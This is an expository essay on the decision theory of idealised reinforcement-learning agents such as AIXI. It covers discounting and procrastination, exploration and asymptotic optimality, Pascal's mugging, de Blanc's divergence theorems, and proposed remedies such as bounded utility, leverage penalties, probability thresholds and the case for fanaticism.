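*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compares three of these rules in a small simulation. At each step the agent can collect a reward of 4 or move along a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Collecting the 4 sends it back to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes the small reward collects 792, and one that always follows the path collects 33,000. The agent knows how the environment works, so it has nothing to learn, but it chooses its actions by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead (seven for power discounting).

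With geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and always followed the path for γ of 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because the sampling was too imprecise to separate options of similar value. The researchers found no time-inconsistent actions at any γ.

The hyperbolic agent procrastinated at one setting, κ = 1.8. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then follow the path for six steps, so it never started on the path and earned 792. The power-discounting agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to follow the path occasionally, and by the end followed it all the time. It earned 15,412, and none of its actions were inconsistent.

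Lamont and colleagues regard these results as confirming the theory, but the results don't fit the discount weights they give. At κ = 1.8, following the path immediately is worth 1,000/10 = 100, against 4 + 1,000/11.8 ≈ 89 for taking the small reward first, so the agent should start at once. The agents that followed the path had a higher κ, which should make them less patient. The power-discounting agent should also have followed it from the first step, when the large reward was worth about 160 and six small ones about 10 in total. The simulation's settings or its approximate search may explain the mismatch.

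Hyperbolic weights can produce this kind of procrastination. At κ = 10, starting now is worth 1,000/51 ≈ 19.6, taking one small reward first is worth 4 + 1,000/61 ≈ 20.4, and taking two first is worth about 18.4. The agent therefore plans to start at the next step, but when it gets there it faces the same values and delays again.

### What discounting does to learning

The agents discussed so far know their environments. An agent that has to learn its environment must sometimes give up reward to explore, and its discount function determines how much exploration it needs. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal indefinitely, as can infinite-horizon agents and agents with any fixed prior. In some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring, so it never discovers the rewards it has missed.

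Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any other agent could do better. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its future discounted reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a class. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall goes to zero, so it can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. Their class contains every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

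They found that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for any computable discount function. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), no policy is even weakly optimal. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 1/4. In some environments, an agent that takes the second action at every step from t to 2t receives a reward of 1 at every step after that. An agent at step 1,000 therefore needs 1,000 steps to check for this rule. If it finds nothing, it has to check again later, because the rule may apply only to later steps. By the end of each check, the agent has spent half of all its steps on that check, so its average shortfall never goes to zero. If it stops checking, it may miss a reward large enough, under its own weights, to justify the wait.

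A weakly optimal policy exists for geometric discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward that takes 1,000 steps to unlock is worth almost nothing, so an agent that never finds it loses little by its own standard. Lattimore and Hutter's policy usually acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that fits its history. At step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. These bursts add up to only about a hundred steps in the first million, but they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

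"Eventually" can be a very long time. At γ = 0.99, the bursts don't reach the 459 steps that hold 99% of the discount weight until well after step 10^100. The policy is also incomputable. Any computable deterministic policy will fail in some computable environment, such as one that predicts the agent's action and rewards it only for taking a different one.

These results complicate the case for a growing horizon. A growing horizon can help an agent with a limited problem, such as choosing among slot machines. But when the environment could be any computable one, it also gives the agent more distant opportunities to explore, and the agent may have to spend too much of its life exploring them.

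Later agents get better guarantees by randomising. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its horizon is bounded. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for example by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) takes a random action at a small fixed rate. It comes close to optimal in the long run, and the remaining shortfall depends on that rate.

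More exploration can leave an agent worse off. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can explore its way into a trap it cannot escape and still count as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Orseau's follow-up paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), concludes that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational available, even though it is sometimes suboptimal. If AIXI's beliefs imply that an untested action is probably a trap, it has good reason to avoid that action, even if it then never learns that the action was safe.

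## Why can a tiny chance of a vast payoff take over an agent's decisions?

The value formula multiplies each possible payoff by its probability. This usually protects an agent from wild promises, because the more a stranger offers, the less likely he is to deliver. But an agent loses this protection if it assigns higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses and has no upper limit on utility. Payoffs can then grow much faster than their probabilities shrink, so the least likely outcomes have most of the influence on the agent's decisions.

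### The two muggings

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number so large that it needs its own notation. The threat could be real only if our world were a computer simulation, the stranger had a link to someone outside it, and the outer world had an unimaginably powerful computer. Yudkowsky accepts that these requirements make the story far less probable than it sounds in English. He imagines a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are characters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by even this probability still leaves a vast number of expected deaths, so an agent that maximises expected utility would pay the five dollars.

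Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* replaces the threat with a promise and uses much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to repay him the next day with a profit. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times the money at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal replies that he is much less likely to get 20,000 livres than 100. A bigger offer is no more attractive as long as the probability Pascal assigns to it falls at least as fast as the payoff grows.

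The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks instead how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^16), which commits him to a probability that doesn't depend on the size of the promise. He values the 10 livres at one happy day, and he considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore break even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, and he hands over his wallet.

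Yudkowsky thinks these numbers are too small to show the real problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he writes that he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers, which is low enough for him to refuse the offer. A simplicity prior gives a similar result, since a 60-bit program has a prior weight of about 10^−18 and a program that simulates a world containing such a stranger would surely be longer. The same reasoning justifies refusing an offer to save 10^100 lives if the program needs more than 332 bits. Bostrom's mugger succeeds because Pascal agrees to a single probability for every promise. To exploit an agent that calculates a separate probability for each promise, the mugger needs payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

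### Huge numbers with short descriptions

Knuth's up-arrow notation can express such numbers. A single arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. A double arrow means repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. 3 raised to that power is 3↑↑4, which has about 3.6 trillion digits. A triple arrow repeats the double-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, equals 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

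A short program can compute a huge number such as 3↑↑↑3 by repeating a simple operation. Running it would take an enormous amount of time and memory, but the universal prior depends only on the program's length. A world with 3↑↑↑3 people may therefore be only slightly less probable than a similar world with three.

Most large numbers have no short description. A program needs about 332 bits to specify a typical 100-digit number, which lowers the program's prior weight by a factor of about 10^100. This penalty roughly cancels the size of the payoff. If muggers could only name numbers like these, they would gain little by naming larger ones.

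An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, works through a case where the balance fails. The case involves programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far and then simulate a long, happy human life m↑↑↑m times. The programs differ only in m, so each is about C + log₂ m bits long, where C is a large constant, and has a prior weight of about 2^(−C)/m. Going from m = 2 to m = 3 reduces this weight by a third but raises the number of happy lives from 4 to a tower of more than seven trillion threes.

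The constant C may be enormous, since it covers a lifetime of observations, but its size makes little difference. Even 3↑↑4, which is tiny by these standards, outweighs the penalty for 12 trillion bits of program length, or about 1.5 terabytes.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that anyone who can imagine a payoff of 3↑↑↑↑3 can just as easily imagine a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied that the agent has to calculate its probabilities from its prior rather than pick them, and that a simplicity prior can't give such a low probability to a story with a fairly short description.

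The same prior works well for prediction. Each program gives a percept a probability between 0 and 1, so a program with a weight of 2^(−100) can change the agent's prediction by at most 2^(−100). *Pascal's Muggle* points out that utilities have no such limit, so a program with a negligible effect on the agent's predictions can still determine the agent's actions.

### When the sum has no value

Suppose an agent considers environments numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and environment n has probability 2^(−n). The agent's expected utility is the sum, over all environments, of each one's probability times the agent's utility there. If that utility is 1.5^n, the terms are 0.75, 0.5625, 0.42 and so on, and they add up to 3. If it is 3^n, the terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and the sum grows without limit.

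| Environments counted | Sum if utility is 1.5^n | Sum if utility is 3^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.83 | 170 |
| 20 | 2.99 | 9,973 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

If an agent stops after 100 environments, its expected utility is finite. But with a utility of 3^n, the ten least likely environments provide 98% of the total, although their combined probability is below 10^−27. If the agent counts ten more, those ten provide 98% of the new total, so its choices depend on where it stops.

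### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc proved that this problem is unavoidable for a large class of agents. The simpler version of his result is in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), where the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and gets utility from the output of the next one. De Blanc showed that if the utility function is computable, the expected utility of an untried input converges if and only if utility is bounded.

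The second version, by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers agents such as AIXI that act and observe repeatedly. It makes three main assumptions:

- Every computable environment has a positive probability, and a computable rule gives a positive lower bound on that probability. The universal prior qualifies because the bound can be based on program length.
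- Utility depends only on the agent's sequence of percepts.
- Utility is computably unbounded from above. This means that a program can examine a finite record of percepts and certify that every continuation is worth at least a certain amount, and that some records certify amounts above any given limit.

For example, suppose each percept is 1 or 0, and utility is the number of 1s before the first 0 (or zero if no 0 ever arrives). If the percepts begin 1, 1, 1, 0, utility is 3 whatever follows. A longer run of 1s before the first 0 gives a higher utility, with no upper limit.

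Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof relies on a function B that grows faster than any function a program can compute. If we number all the programs that need no input, B(n) is the largest output among the programs numbered up to n that eventually stop. B is closely related to the busy beaver numbers, a famous example of such growth.

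1. **B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.** Suppose some computable function f were an exception. Then we could add a constant c large enough that f(n) + c is greater than B(n) for every n. A standard result, the recursion theorem, lets us write a program that finds its own number m and outputs f(m) + c. But B(m) is the largest output of any program numbered up to m, including this one, so B(m) is at least f(m) + c. This is a contradiction.
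2. **Programs with large outputs give environments with large utility.** From any program that outputs N, we can build an environment that runs the program, searches for a record certified to be worth at least N, and feeds that record to the agent. The environment also reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, and it ignores the agent's actions.
3. **The probabilities of these environments shrink at a computable rate.** A program can carry out the construction in step 2, and the first assumption provides a computable lower bound on the probability of each resulting environment. Let 1/q(n) be the smallest of these bounds among the environments built from programs numbered up to n. Then q is a computable function.
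4. **Infinitely many terms are at least 1.** By step 1, B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n. For each of these, take the program that outputs B(n). Its environment has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/q(n), so their product is at least 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't have a finite value. It is infinite if no negative terms offset them, and may be undefined if enough do.

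More evidence doesn't help, because the environments in the proof fit the agent's history perfectly. As the agent learns, it rules out other environments, so the probability of those in the proof can only stay the same or rise. A harsher penalty for complexity doesn't help either, as long as the penalty is computable. Even if we replaced 2^(−length) with one divided by a tower of threes as high as the program is long, B would still outgrow the tower infinitely often.

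### Why the agent needs no mugger

These theorems mean that the agent has a problem even before a stranger speaks to it. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* calls this "chronic Pascal's mugging". Yudkowsky writes in *Pascal's Muggle* that he failed to make the point clear in his original post. Remote possibilities of affecting 3↑↑4 people would dominate the agent's decisions, and even more remote possibilities of affecting 3↑↑5 people would outweigh those possibilities.

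Comparing policies directly does not avoid the problem. The environments in de Blanc's proof ignore the agent's actions, so they add the same terms to every policy, and perhaps we could leave those terms out. But other environments deliver the valuable record only if the agent first raises its left hand, and otherwise deliver some fixed, dull record. By the same argument, these contribute infinitely many terms of at least 1 in favour of raising the left hand. A matching set of environments does the same for the right hand, so the difference between the two policies is also undefined.

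De Blanc suggests four solutions. The simplest is to bound the utility function, which guarantees convergence. AIXI already does this by capping its rewards. Another is to consider fewer environments. A third is to use an uncomputable utility function. His example is the complexity of the percept sequence (the length of the shortest program that generates it), which has no upper limit but can still have a finite expected value.

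The fourth is to base utility on something other than percepts. De Blanc considers the percept assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable in his paper, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. Without this assumption his theorem no longer applies, and whether expected utility converges depends on the particular utility function. However, dropping the assumption seems to help only in limited cases. Programs that simulate m↑↑↑m happy lives create value that the agent never perceives, and expected utility still diverges if each extra life counts equally, including exact copies.

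### Pascal's wager and the St Petersburg game

The mugging offers a finite payoff, though people often treat it as a new version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The wager requires only that the probability of the reward be greater than zero, as Pasternack explains in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. A one-in-two chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite reward both have infinite expected value, so it makes no difference how sceptical the agent is. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", so rejecting infinite values on principle answers the wager but not the mugging. The agent's scepticism does affect the mugging, and Pascal would have kept his wallet if he had put the probability below one in 10^18.

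The prizes in the St Petersburg game are also all finite. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, although the player has a three-quarters chance of winning no more than $4. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. Early solutions relied on the fact that extra money matters less to someone who is already rich, but the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the paradox back. Modern versions therefore state the prizes directly in units of utility.

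The St. Petersburg game corresponds to a utility of 2^n in the toy example, so every term is exactly 1 and the sum grows very slowly. If the bank can pay at most 2^40 dollars, or about 1.1 trillion, the game is worth only $41. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the paradox because no bank has unlimited money. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites a reply by Hájek and Smithson that even a tiny chance that the bank has unlimited money makes the offer infinitely valuable. An agent that rules nothing out therefore can't dismiss the game as unrealistic.

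A single promise from a mugger has a finite expected value, so the formula gives a definite answer, and the only problem is that the answer is absurd. In the St Petersburg game, each outcome adds a finite amount to the expected value, but the sum of these amounts is infinite. De Blanc's theorems connect the two cases. The agent's uncertainty about its environment has the same effect as the coin, and each story a mugger might tell is one of the possible outcomes.

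Some people also use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal based on very high stakes. Yudkowsky objects to this in *Pascal's Muggle*, because high stakes don't imply a low probability. He also argues that the observable universe, with about 10^80 atoms, is too small to cause the problem he had in mind. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells Bostrom's story without magic. Its mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. If that future has a finite maximum size, the expected utility converges and de Blanc's theorems don't apply, but there is still the question of whether an agent should act on such a small probability.

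### Would an opposite promise cancel the first?

A common reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some would reward the opposite behaviour. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't. Since all the rewards are infinite, one can easily argue that they cancel out.

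Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the mugger might kill everyone if he gets the money and spare them if he doesn't. One commenter observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could also cause a catastrophe in some outer world, but nobody avoids typing it, because it could just as well prevent one.

With finite payoffs, however, the two sides have to match almost perfectly. Suppose an agent believes that 10^100 people will die with probability 10^−30 if it refuses to pay, and that paying lowers this probability by 10^−60. The two probabilities agree to about thirty significant figures, but paying still saves 10^40 lives in expectation. Yudkowsky notes that with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)) would outweigh everything else.

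A simplicity prior gives no reason to expect such a close match. Many programs of different lengths describe a stranger who kills if the agent refuses, and many others describe one who kills if it pays. Making the first kind of program one bit shorter would double its weight. The threat is also at least slight evidence that refusing is the dangerous choice, because people do what they say more often than they do the opposite. This evidence is weaker if the stranger has an obvious motive to lie, but it would have to be completely worthless for the cancellation to work. The case of "QWERTYUIOP" is more balanced because nobody has made a threat about it, but an agent that calculated the probabilities might still find them unequal.

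The difference could also favour refusing. The agent would then keep its five dollars, but only because it had calculated that paying was slightly more likely to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. It would give up anything else in its world for an equally slight reduction in that risk.

Another commenter argued that refusing is the better policy because an agent known to pay would attract more muggers. This is a good reason for a person to refuse, but it is hard to show that it outweighs the threat, since the losses to later muggers are small compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. The agent might also save its money in case it meets a more credible mugger. But, as someone replied, an agent that makes its decisions around future muggings still has the same problem.

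## What would stop the mugger, and at what price?

The simplest defence against a mugger is to limit the payoff, as AIXI does by capping its rewards. But the cap limits the reward at each step, and a mugger can promise more steps.

Suppose an agent adds up its rewards without discounting, and each reward is between 0 and 1. A stranger offers to extend its life by 10^15 steps with a reward of 1 at each, and the agent gives this a probability of 10^−12. The offer is worth 10^−12 × 10^15 = 1,000, so the agent will give up a guaranteed total reward of 100 for it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, no future is worth more than 100. The same offer is worth at most 10^−12 × 100 = 10^−10, and promising more steps can't raise it above that. Threats are limited too, because the worst the stranger can do is reduce all future rewards to zero.

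If the total reward can't exceed B, an offer with probability p is worth at most p × B, so an agent asked to give up a reward of 1 will refuse any offer with a probability below 1/B. With geometric discounting, B equals the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which puts this threshold at 1 in 100 for γ = 0.99 and one in a million for γ = 0.999999. Making the agent plan further ahead therefore also makes it easier to mug. A finite lifetime gives little protection if it is as long as the 2^65,536 steps that Hutter suggested. Any program shorter than 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes, has a prior weight above 2^(−65,536), so the agent can still accept the offer if the mugger's story fits into such a program.

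### A threat built into the prior

A cap on total reward limits the influence of improbable threats, but it doesn't help if the agent's prior makes a threat probable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct such a prior, a "dogmatic prior" that can hold AIXI to almost any policy. For any policy that a computer could follow, they define an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior would predict until the agent deviates from the policy, and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

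The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive probability. As long as the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so it never sees evidence against the threat and stays as convinced as it was at the start.

On a scale where 1 means the maximum reward at every future step, disobeying is worth 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Obeying is worth the policy's expected value under the ordinary prior, so AIXI will obey as long as that value is above ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that disobedience means zero reward forever, and it will follow a policy such as paying every stranger who asks unless it expects that policy to earn less than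 about 1% of the maximum reward.

AIXI assigns the threat a high probability, so this isn't Pascal's mugging. Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration. A single disobedient action would show that the threat was empty, but it would be a disaster if the threat were real. An ordinary simplicity prior also includes such threats, some for and some against any given policy. When total reward has a low cap, a tiny imbalance between them has only a tiny effect.

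### Three ways to rank long shots

A cap is harder to justify for an agent whose goal is to save lives, since the billionth life seems to matter as much as the first. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the alternatives are also unattractive. In its opening story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

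Their general argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Then the devil can make every trade an improvement.
2. A finite number of slight drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero. With drops of 0.1%, it takes 27,618 trades to get below one in 10^12.
3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the last ticket is better than the first.

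An agent that accepts all three steps is reckless: it will give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some vast finite payoff. An agent that rejects the first step is timid. At some point it will refuse a slight drop in probability no matter how much the payoff grows, however strictly one defines "slight". An agent that rejects the third step has non-transitive preferences. It might prefer each ticket to the one before it but the first ticket to the last, so a trader could charge it a small fee for every exchange and bring it back to the ticket it started with. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside and compare the drawbacks of the other two.

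### Bounding the utility function

An expected-utility maximiser is timid exactly when its utility function has an upper bound. Consider an agent that values n happy lives at n/(n + 10^10). Ten billion lives are worth 1/2, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. If there are no other lives, a 10^−12 chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives is worth about 10^−12, or about a hundredth as much as one life, so the agent wouldn't give up a life for it.

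Beckstead and Thomas object that a bound on utility makes an agent's choices depend on distant events that it can't affect. Suppose the agent learns that 10^13 happy people live in another galaxy. Its utility is now so close to the bound that one more life adds only about 10^−16. The mugger's promise is worth about 10^−15, so the agent would give up nearly ten lives for it, although it wouldn't have given up even one if the other galaxy were empty.

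The utility function −2^(−n), which Russell (2021) considers in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, avoids this problem. It rises towards 0 as n grows, and adding k distant lives multiplies every utility by 2^(−k), so the agent's ranking of its options doesn't change. But if negative values of n stand for miserable lives, utility has no lower bound. At n = −40 it is already about −1.1 × 10^12. Starting from n = 0, the agent would accept a certain loss of one life to avoid a one-in-10^12 chance of losing 40. This utility function therefore protects the agent against promises but not against threats like the one Yudkowsky's mugger makes.

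A utility function bounded above and below can still lead to strange choices. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss decides between 10^10 years of happy life and an hour of misery. A second gamble lengthens the happy life to 10^80 years but adds one second to the misery. If 10^10 happy years already bring utility close to its upper bound, the agent may prefer the first gamble to avoid the extra second of misery. Bounded agents also take some long shots. In a utopia with an excellent recorded history, helping everyone may add almost nothing to total utility. The agent might instead help a few people in a way that works only if the records are a hoax and the past was terrible, because only then could total utility rise much.

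The agent also has to be certain that the bounded function is the right one. If it is unsure between several utility functions and maximises a weighted sum of them, a single unbounded function makes the whole sum unbounded. If that function has a weight of one in a million, the mugger just has to promise a million times as much. Beckstead and Thomas mention that the agent could avoid this by following only the function it considers most likely to be right.

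### Penalising claims of huge influence

Another remedy, called a leverage penalty, leaves utilities unchanged and lowers the probability the agent assigns to the mugger's story. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it, and Yudkowsky discusses it in *Pascal's Muggle*. If one person can decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, hardly anyone is in that person's position. An agent should therefore divide the probability that it is in such a position by the number of people affected.

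The penalty cancels the payoff. If the rest of the story has a probability of 10^−20, an offer to save N lives has a probability of about 10^−20/N, so its expected value is about 10^−20 lives whatever N is. The total expected utility also converges, because each story contributes no more than its simplicity weight, and these weights add up to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply because no computable rule gives a lower bound on the penalised probabilities.

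Yudkowsky mainly objects that good evidence could never convince the agent. Suppose the mugger claims he can save a googolplex of lives and, when the agent doubts him, makes a giant silhouette of himself appear in the sky. If this sight is 10^30 times as likely if his story is true than if it is false, the odds improve by a factor of 10^30. The penalty had reduced them by a factor of 10^(10^100), so the agent should still be sure that he is lying. The agent would also have to reject a sound physics experiment if the result implied that humanity could have enough descendants.

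One reply is that the agent can act on evidence without believing the story. After the silhouette appears, the offer is worth 10^−20 × 10^30 = 10^10 lives, so the agent pays even though it is almost certain that the mugger is a fraud. How much it will pay depends on the strength of his evidence, not the size of his claim. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd and unsatisfying but knows of no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and leverage.

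The leverage penalty makes most sense when the payoff consists of people, because the agent can reason that it would probably have been one of them. It can't reason this way if a mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips. The penalty also doesn't escape Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma, because the thought experiment stipulates the probabilities on the devil's tickets. An agent with a leverage penalty and an unbounded utility function is still reckless, though it expects almost never to receive an offer like the devil's.

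### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a version of this idea, which he calls Nicolausian discounting. An agent that ignored every outcome less likely than one in a billion, for example, would keep its wallet whatever the mugger promised.

If an agent ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, it is hard to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion and the agent receives one of two equally likely percepts at each step. After 30 steps, every possible history has a probability of 2^(−30), which is below the threshold. If each history counts as an outcome, the agent ignores its entire future beyond that point. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a one-half chance of ten happy years. As a single outcome, this is well above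 the threshold, but each specific way those years could go is below it.

One suggested repair is tail discounting, in which the agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores those in the worst and best tails, except to break ties. If the threshold is ε, an outcome is in the best tail when the chance of doing at least that well is less than ε. How finely one divides the outcomes no longer matters, but the threshold still does. The agent would prefer one life with a probability just above the threshold to 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. With a threshold of 0.00001, it will still give up any sure thing for a large enough payoff with a probability of 0.000011, so the mugger can still succeed by making his promise slightly more believable.

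Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems when choices are repeated. Suppose an agent ignores risks below one in a million and can repeatedly take a shortcut that has a one-in-two-million chance of killing it. If it evaluates each trip separately, it takes the shortcut every time, and over a million trips it has about a 39% chance of dying. It would refuse if it evaluated all million trips as one plan, but it would abandon that decision if it went back to evaluating each trip separately, because each risk is still below the threshold. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that agents who discount small probabilities can also lose money through a series of trades, and that this counts against the approach.

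Shrinking small probabilities without setting them to zero doesn't stop the mugger. In one well-known theory of risk aversion, the agent replaces each probability p with a weight, such as p². Squaring turns 10^−12 into 10^−24, but the mugger can offset this by promising 10^12 times as much. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the agent remains reckless unless its utility function is bounded.

### Infinite and non-standard utilities

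Allowing infinite utilities makes matters worse for a reckless agent. However small the probability of winning, some finite payoff is large enough for it to give up a sure thing for the gamble. An infinite payoff would be even better, so it prefers any chance of one to any finite certainty. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. It would spend nearly all its resources looking for one when it could have built a utopia, and it would continue until it was completely certain of failure. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, adds that it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of gaining and losing infinite value cancelled out in every decision.

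Beckstead and Thomas think the practical effect might be small for now, since helping humanity to survive and flourish is probably the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But the reasons for action would change. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover an infinite reward.

Non-standard number systems, which contain infinities of different sizes and positive numbers smaller than any positive fraction, can remove some of the oddities. With ordinary infinity, the St Petersburg game has the same value as a version that always pays one unit more. In a non-standard system, the second version can be worth one unit more. But the mugger's offer remains just as attractive, because its value is an ordinary finite number multiplied by an ordinary finite probability. To resist it, the agent would have to give unlikely outcomes an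 infinitely small weight. Tail discounting can do this, but it makes the agent timid.

### Could accepting the gamble be right?

Since every remedy has a drawback, some philosophers argue that recklessness is correct. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) uses "fanaticism" for nearly the same property. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down attractive trades and let remote events affect present choices. They must also either rank very similar gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, and they must often fail to rank gambles as they already know they would if they learned more.

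The last of these points comes from his Indology argument, which relies on stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose an agent prefers 100 lives for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of a billion lives. The agent is also unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which its choice can't affect. Say it considers all totals from zero to a billion equally likely.

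The safe option raises the overall total to at least half a billion only if the ancient total was within 100 of that level, which has a probability of 10^−7. The risky option does so if the gamble pays off and the ancient total was below half a billion, which has a probability of 5 × 10^−7. The risky option is therefore more likely to reach that level. It isn't more likely to reach very low levels, so the full argument needs a background that gives enough probability to extremely good and extremely bad histories. With a suitable background and a large enough prize, the risky option dominates, and the agent must choose it.

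But if archaeologists established exactly what had happened, the agent would return to the safe option, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. If the agent already knows how it would choose after years of research, it should be able to choose that way now.

Russell found that the premises of this argument contradict each other. A fanatical agent must value some version of the St Petersburg game above any of the game's possible outcomes. Suppose it can play one of two such games, where the second has slightly better prizes. The second game dominates the first, so the agent prefers it. But the agent knows in advance that once it learns the second game's result, whatever that is, it will have a finite prize that it values less than the unplayed first game. Fanatics therefore make the mistake that Wilkinson attributes to their opponents.

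Russell raises a similar problem for Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. The argument draws on the idea of separability, according to which adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates lives instead of paying dollars, and let X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case. W is clearly better than X and better than Y. An extra coin now determines how X and Y depend on the result of W:

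| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2W − 1 |
| Y | 2W − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2W | 2W |

Both rows have the right probabilities. X, for example, creates 1 life half the time, 3 lives a quarter of the time and 7 an eighth of the time. If separability holds, having W in both galaxies must be better than having X in one and Y in the other. But both arrangements always create the same number of lives, 2W. So if only the number of lives matters, separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

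One can repair both arguments for fanaticism by weakening their principles. Separability is consistent if it applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's conclusion. But Russell sees no clear reason to accept the restricted principle without the general one. He also points out that maximising a bounded utility function respects both stochastic dominance and the principle that an agent shouldn't act against what it knows it will conclude later. But then distant events may affect local choices, or extra lives in one galaxy can't always make up for losses in another. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he considers all the consistent views very strange.

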